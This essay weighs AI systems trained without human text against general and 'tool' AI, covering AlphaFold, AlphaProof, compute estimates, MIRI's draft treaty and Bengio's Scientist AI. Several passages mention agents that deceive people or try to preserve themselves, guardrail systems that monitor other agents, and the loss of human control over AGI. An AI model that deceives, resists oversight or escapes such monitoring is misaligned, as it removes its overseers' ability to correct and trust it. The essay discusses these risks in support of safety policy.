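Science-only AI is still practical for some tasks. Developers can already build systems that predict protein structures or find short algorithms without training on human prose. But systems that prove theorems across mathematics have so far needed human text, and choosing which questions deserve study depends on what people care about.

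The systems that worked had either exact rules, as AlphaTensor did, or plentiful measurements, as AlphaFold did. They also had a clear score, so training could reward small improvements. Those that learned by trial and error needed a verifier that used little compute too, because they had to check an enormous number of attempts. AlphaFold didn't need one because it learned instead from measured structures and from the predictions of an earlier network trained on those structures.

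Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building AGI, writes in his online essay Keep The Future Human that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task people can do, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do it better. That may be true, but much of science is turning vague questions into well-defined tasks.

### Four tasks

| Task | What a system can learn from | Quick mechanical check? | Score that shows small improvements? | Practical without human text? |
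|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | Many measurements | No, a laboratory has to measure the protein | Yes, distance from the measured structure | Yes, where measurements are plentiful |
| Finding a short algorithm | Exact rules | Yes | Yes, the number of steps | Yes, once people have set up the problem |
| Proving a new theorem | Exact rules, plus a supply of statements to prove | Yes | Rarely, since a proof either passes or fails | In plane geometry; elsewhere only for elementary results so far |
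| Choosing what to investigate | Past choices that people made | No | No | Only within a question that people have set |

Training on more text would probably do little to improve protein structure prediction, but drug companies improved a shared model by adding their private measurements. Paying for experiments would therefore be a good way to build a better AlphaFold.

Science-only systems can still find algorithms, but they no longer lead. AlphaEvolve, which relies on Gemini, has overtaken AlphaTensor on 4-by-4 matrices. A team that wanted to avoid models trained on human data could use AlphaTensor's method or Kauers and Moosbauer's random walk, but it would not match some of the best results. It would also have to design a new game or a new kind of step for each problem.

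Theorem proving meets the conditions only in part. A proof checker is exact, but it rejects nearly correct proofs along with bad ones, so a network learns nothing until it starts to succeed. AlphaGeometry avoided this problem because its engine generated proofs for the network to imitate. MINIMO had no such engine and has proved only textbook theorems. The stronger general provers were all trained first on human text.

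As a compromise, a developer might train a prover only on mathematical prose and code, the mixture that AlphaProof's network was first trained on. But AlphaProof also relied on Gemini, which was trained on much broader data, for its practice problems, so the developer would need another way to produce them. The prover could also still learn from its training data how mathematicians judge an argument.

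Choosing what to investigate is the hardest of the four for a system that knows nothing about people. A narrow system can help once people have chosen a goal. For example, a laboratory that wants accurate protein structures could use AlphaFold's confidence scores to decide which protein to measure next. But no measurement can settle whether a laboratory should study proteins or batteries. MINIMO, which picked questions by difficulty alone, produced long but pointless theorems.

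Aguirre would leave such choices to people. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he writes that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist because "we have those!" He would give scientists powerful tools instead. This division of labour works as long as people can keep up with what the tools produce. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest that mathematics reviewers are already struggling to keep up, although a general model produced them.

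### What narrow and general systems cost

Training a narrow system often takes less computation than training a general one, but not always. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token of text. The 3.3-billion-parameter version of AlphaGeometry 2's model caught up with its pretrained counterpart after 200 billion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

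AlphaProof's practice at proving theorems took about 80,000 TPU days, which is harder to convert into operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips at half capacity would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ per chip per day. If a TPU performed between a fifth and all of that number per day, AlphaProof's practice took roughly 1 to 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

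| Training run | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2's 3.3-billion-parameter model, first 200 billion tokens | 4 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaProof's pretraining on code and mathematical text | 3 × 10²³ |
| AlphaProof's practice at proving and disproving | 1 to 7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a general model | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The last two figures come from Scher and colleagues, and the others are estimates that could be off several-fold. Even so, AlphaProof, which can only write proofs in Lean, seems to have needed about as much computing as a general model that was near the frontier in 2025. Much of that computing presumably went into searching for proofs. A narrow system saves the most computing when a hand-built engine does most of the reasoning, as in plane geometry.

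A team that uses an existing general model avoids the cost of training one, but running it on a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes can be expensive.

Upkeep is harder to quantify. AlphaTensor's methods will stay correct without maintenance because the rules of matrix multiplication never change. AlphaFold improves when laboratories measure more structures and someone retrains it. A prover built around a general model, such as Numina-Lean-Agent, can improve whenever a better general model comes out, at almost no cost to its developers.

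In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a language model trained on common biology workflows. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026), the company designed it because biologists have more data than one person can take in and their field has many highly specialised subfields. Working across subfields largely requires reading, which a model trained without human text couldn't do. Ars Technica adds that most large technology companies have made their science models less specialised than GPT-Rosalind.

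### The case for tool AI

Some campaigners want developers to build narrow or limited systems, which they call "tool AI", instead of general ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term in a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. According to *Tool AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, he agreed that an AGI acting as an agent would be dangerous, but thought that nobody needed to build one. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a tool could be just as hard to specify correctly and make safe.

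Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has since taken up the idea. In *The Hopium Wars* he defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He points out that it "just won the Nobel Prize", referring to the 2024 chemistry prize, awarded partly for AlphaFold. He thinks tool AI can deliver nearly everything people are excited about. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports his view that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

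Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would prohibit systems that have all three. He would allow systems with one or two, such as AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Those with two would need careful management.

Tegmark concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His main reply is that waiting unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than hurrying. If people wait and AGI turns out to be safe, almost everyone still gets the benefits later, but if they hurry and it isn't safe, they may lose everything. This argument depends on the length of the wait, because people who die of a curable disease in the meantime never get the benefits. Tegmark thinks a couple of decades would be worth it.

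The mathematics of 2026 fits the case for tool AI awkwardly. Claude is a general model, but Alpöge steered it, so his proof of the Riemann hypothesis could count as work with a tool under Aguirre's definition. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts involved little human direction. Both are evidence that generality is useful in science, but only OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that science would lose much by giving up autonomy.

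Tool AI also differs from science-only AI. A chatbot that only answers questions can be a tool, even though it has learned a great deal about people. The table compares several proposals.

| Proposal | What it limits | Could the system have a human model? |
|---|---|---|
| STEM AI (Hubinger) | The subject matter of training | No |
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | Acting on its own | Yes |
| Tool AI (Tegmark) | Anything people can't control | Yes |
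| Tool AI (Aguirre) | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Yes |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Acting as an agent | Yes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Computing power and research into AI methods | Yes |

### Exemptions from a limit on AI

If governments restricted general AI, a narrow scientific system might need an exemption. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology, not on internet text, and not to the point where they could talk or plan. These conditions are close to a legal definition of science-only AI, but he said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

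Scher and colleagues at MIRI set out a full draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these limits, which according to MIRI should stop anyone from training a superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use.

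By the estimates above, AlphaGeometry 2's 3.3-billion-parameter model would have needed no permission for its first 200 billion tokens. AlphaProof's pretraining would have needed approval, and its practice at proving theorems would probably have broken the ban, because the treaty's definition of training includes self-play. A system like AlphaProof would therefore need a special exemption. The draft allows exemptions, even above the limit, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the treaty's technical director considers safe. The United States or China could veto any exemption.

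No exemption in the draft depends on whether a system has learned about people. But anyone planning a run above 10²² operations would have to give inspectors all of the training data and code, so inspectors could check whether the data included human prose.

From MIRI's point of view, AlphaTensor shows why it would be a mistake to exempt every system without a human model. It has learned nothing about people, but it searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which takes up much of neural networks' computing time. AlphaEvolve has already shortened Gemini's training by finding a faster way to multiply matrices. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, because they estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run just under the limit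 would match one that uses 27 times as many operations today.

Science-only systems would also still have competitors under the treaty, because people could keep using existing general models and train them further, up to 10²³ operations. A laboratory might well choose a general model from before the ban over a new narrow system.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his co-authors propose a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry about agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, so their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be "non-agentic", meaning it would not pursue goals of its own in the world. It would help researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and could act as a guardrail by checking what other AI agents do.

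Scientist AI would learn from human text, which it seems to need for its work as a guardrail. If an agent is about to email a hospital's patients to say, falsely, that their appointments have moved, the guardrail has to predict that some patients will believe the message and miss their treatment to judge whether the email is harmful. A system trained only on physics and chemistry couldn't make that prediction.

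Hubinger's STEM AI avoids learning about people, while Bengio's Scientist AI can learn about them but is meant to have no goals of its own. Bengio's approach is more useful because the system could study human values and help with alignment research. But training on human text may reintroduce agency. Tegmark notes that to predict its training text, a language model has to model the goals of the people who wrote it. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that modelling people adds only slightly to this risk, but Scientist AI depends on their being right or on a reliable way to detect goals the model has picked up.

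### Competition and alignment research

Hubinger asked whether a developer could train STEM AI without losing its lead, and the record since 2020 makes that look doubtful for general reasoning. A company that left out human text would lose most of its customers and the quickest route to a strong prover. Limiting a system to the role of a tool would also put the company at a disadvantage, since a system that waits for a person at each step is slower than one that carries on. The writer Gwern makes this objection in the essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs".

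Tegmark replies that countries would restrict AGI out of self-interest, just as they already require drugs and aircraft to meet safety standards. He calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides would lose control to the machines, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. If governments believed this, competition would no longer be a reason to build AGI.

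Tegmark's comparison with drugs is weaker than he suggests. A country that approves a dangerous drug mainly harms its own patients, but a country that allowed a dangerous AGI could harm everyone, so other countries' strict standards would not protect them. Tegmark partly accounts for this by proposing that the United States and China press other countries to adopt similar rules.

The argument also depends on which outcome people fear most. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep a lead over its adversaries. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the real disagreement is whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who worries more about authoritarian rule may accept the race despite Tegmark's argument.

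Hubinger's other objection was that a system that knows nothing about people can't help with alignment research. This matters most to people who expect AI to do much of that research. Scher and colleagues don't expect this, because they think early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, more capable ones would be more dangerous to create, and neither kind might be trustworthy enough to use. They would rather halt for decades if necessary while people do the work. Under that plan, it matters little that science-only AI can't help.

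Yudkowsky hoped that AI trained only on biology might help make people more intelligent, and that those people could then solve alignment. Like Hubinger's suggestion of emulating a human brain, this would need large advances in a science that is still at an early stage.

### Narrow tools in other hands

A person or program can still use a system with no knowledge of people to harm them. Tegmark expects the first AGI to be a hybrid in which a language model has access to memory, databases, compilers and other tools. A general agent that could run AlphaFold would combine knowledge of protein structures with knowledge of people, and a better science-only tool would make that agent more capable. AlphaProof worked in a similar way on a small scale at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Gemini generated candidate answers and AlphaProof tested them.

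The separation still has some value because engineers can test a narrow tool by itself and log every request an agent sends to it, which is easier than examining what happens inside a single large network. Aguirre favours composite systems of this kind, with components people can monitor. But the separation limits the agent only if the agent can't get the same result elsewhere.

Misuse by people is a more immediate problem. Aguirre calls a tool "not inherently unsafe" rather than safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He points out that someone who wanted a chemical weapon today would have to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable tool could remove that obstacle because it has no conscience. Scher and colleagues (2025) also list new biological weapons as a misuse risk, and say that attacking with them may be much easier than defending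 against them.

Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or other molecules, show the limits of the science-only argument especially clearly. The knowledge that helps a researcher design a treatment can also help someone design something harmful. A general model can sometimes recognise a suspicious request and refuse it, but a model trained only on molecules cannot assess who is asking or why. How much such a tool adds to the danger is uncertain, because making a designed molecule takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

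The safeguards therefore have to work without the model understanding its user. Developers can control who has access, and suppliers can check what they are asked to make. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for language models, although anyone who obtains a model's parameters can try to train the knowledge back in. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which capable systems developers may release to the public.

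These restrictions would conflict with the open science behind resources such as the Protein Data Bank and OpenFold. If a treaty exempted medical technology, as MIRI's draft would allow, each system would need testing for both misuse and signs of general intelligence.
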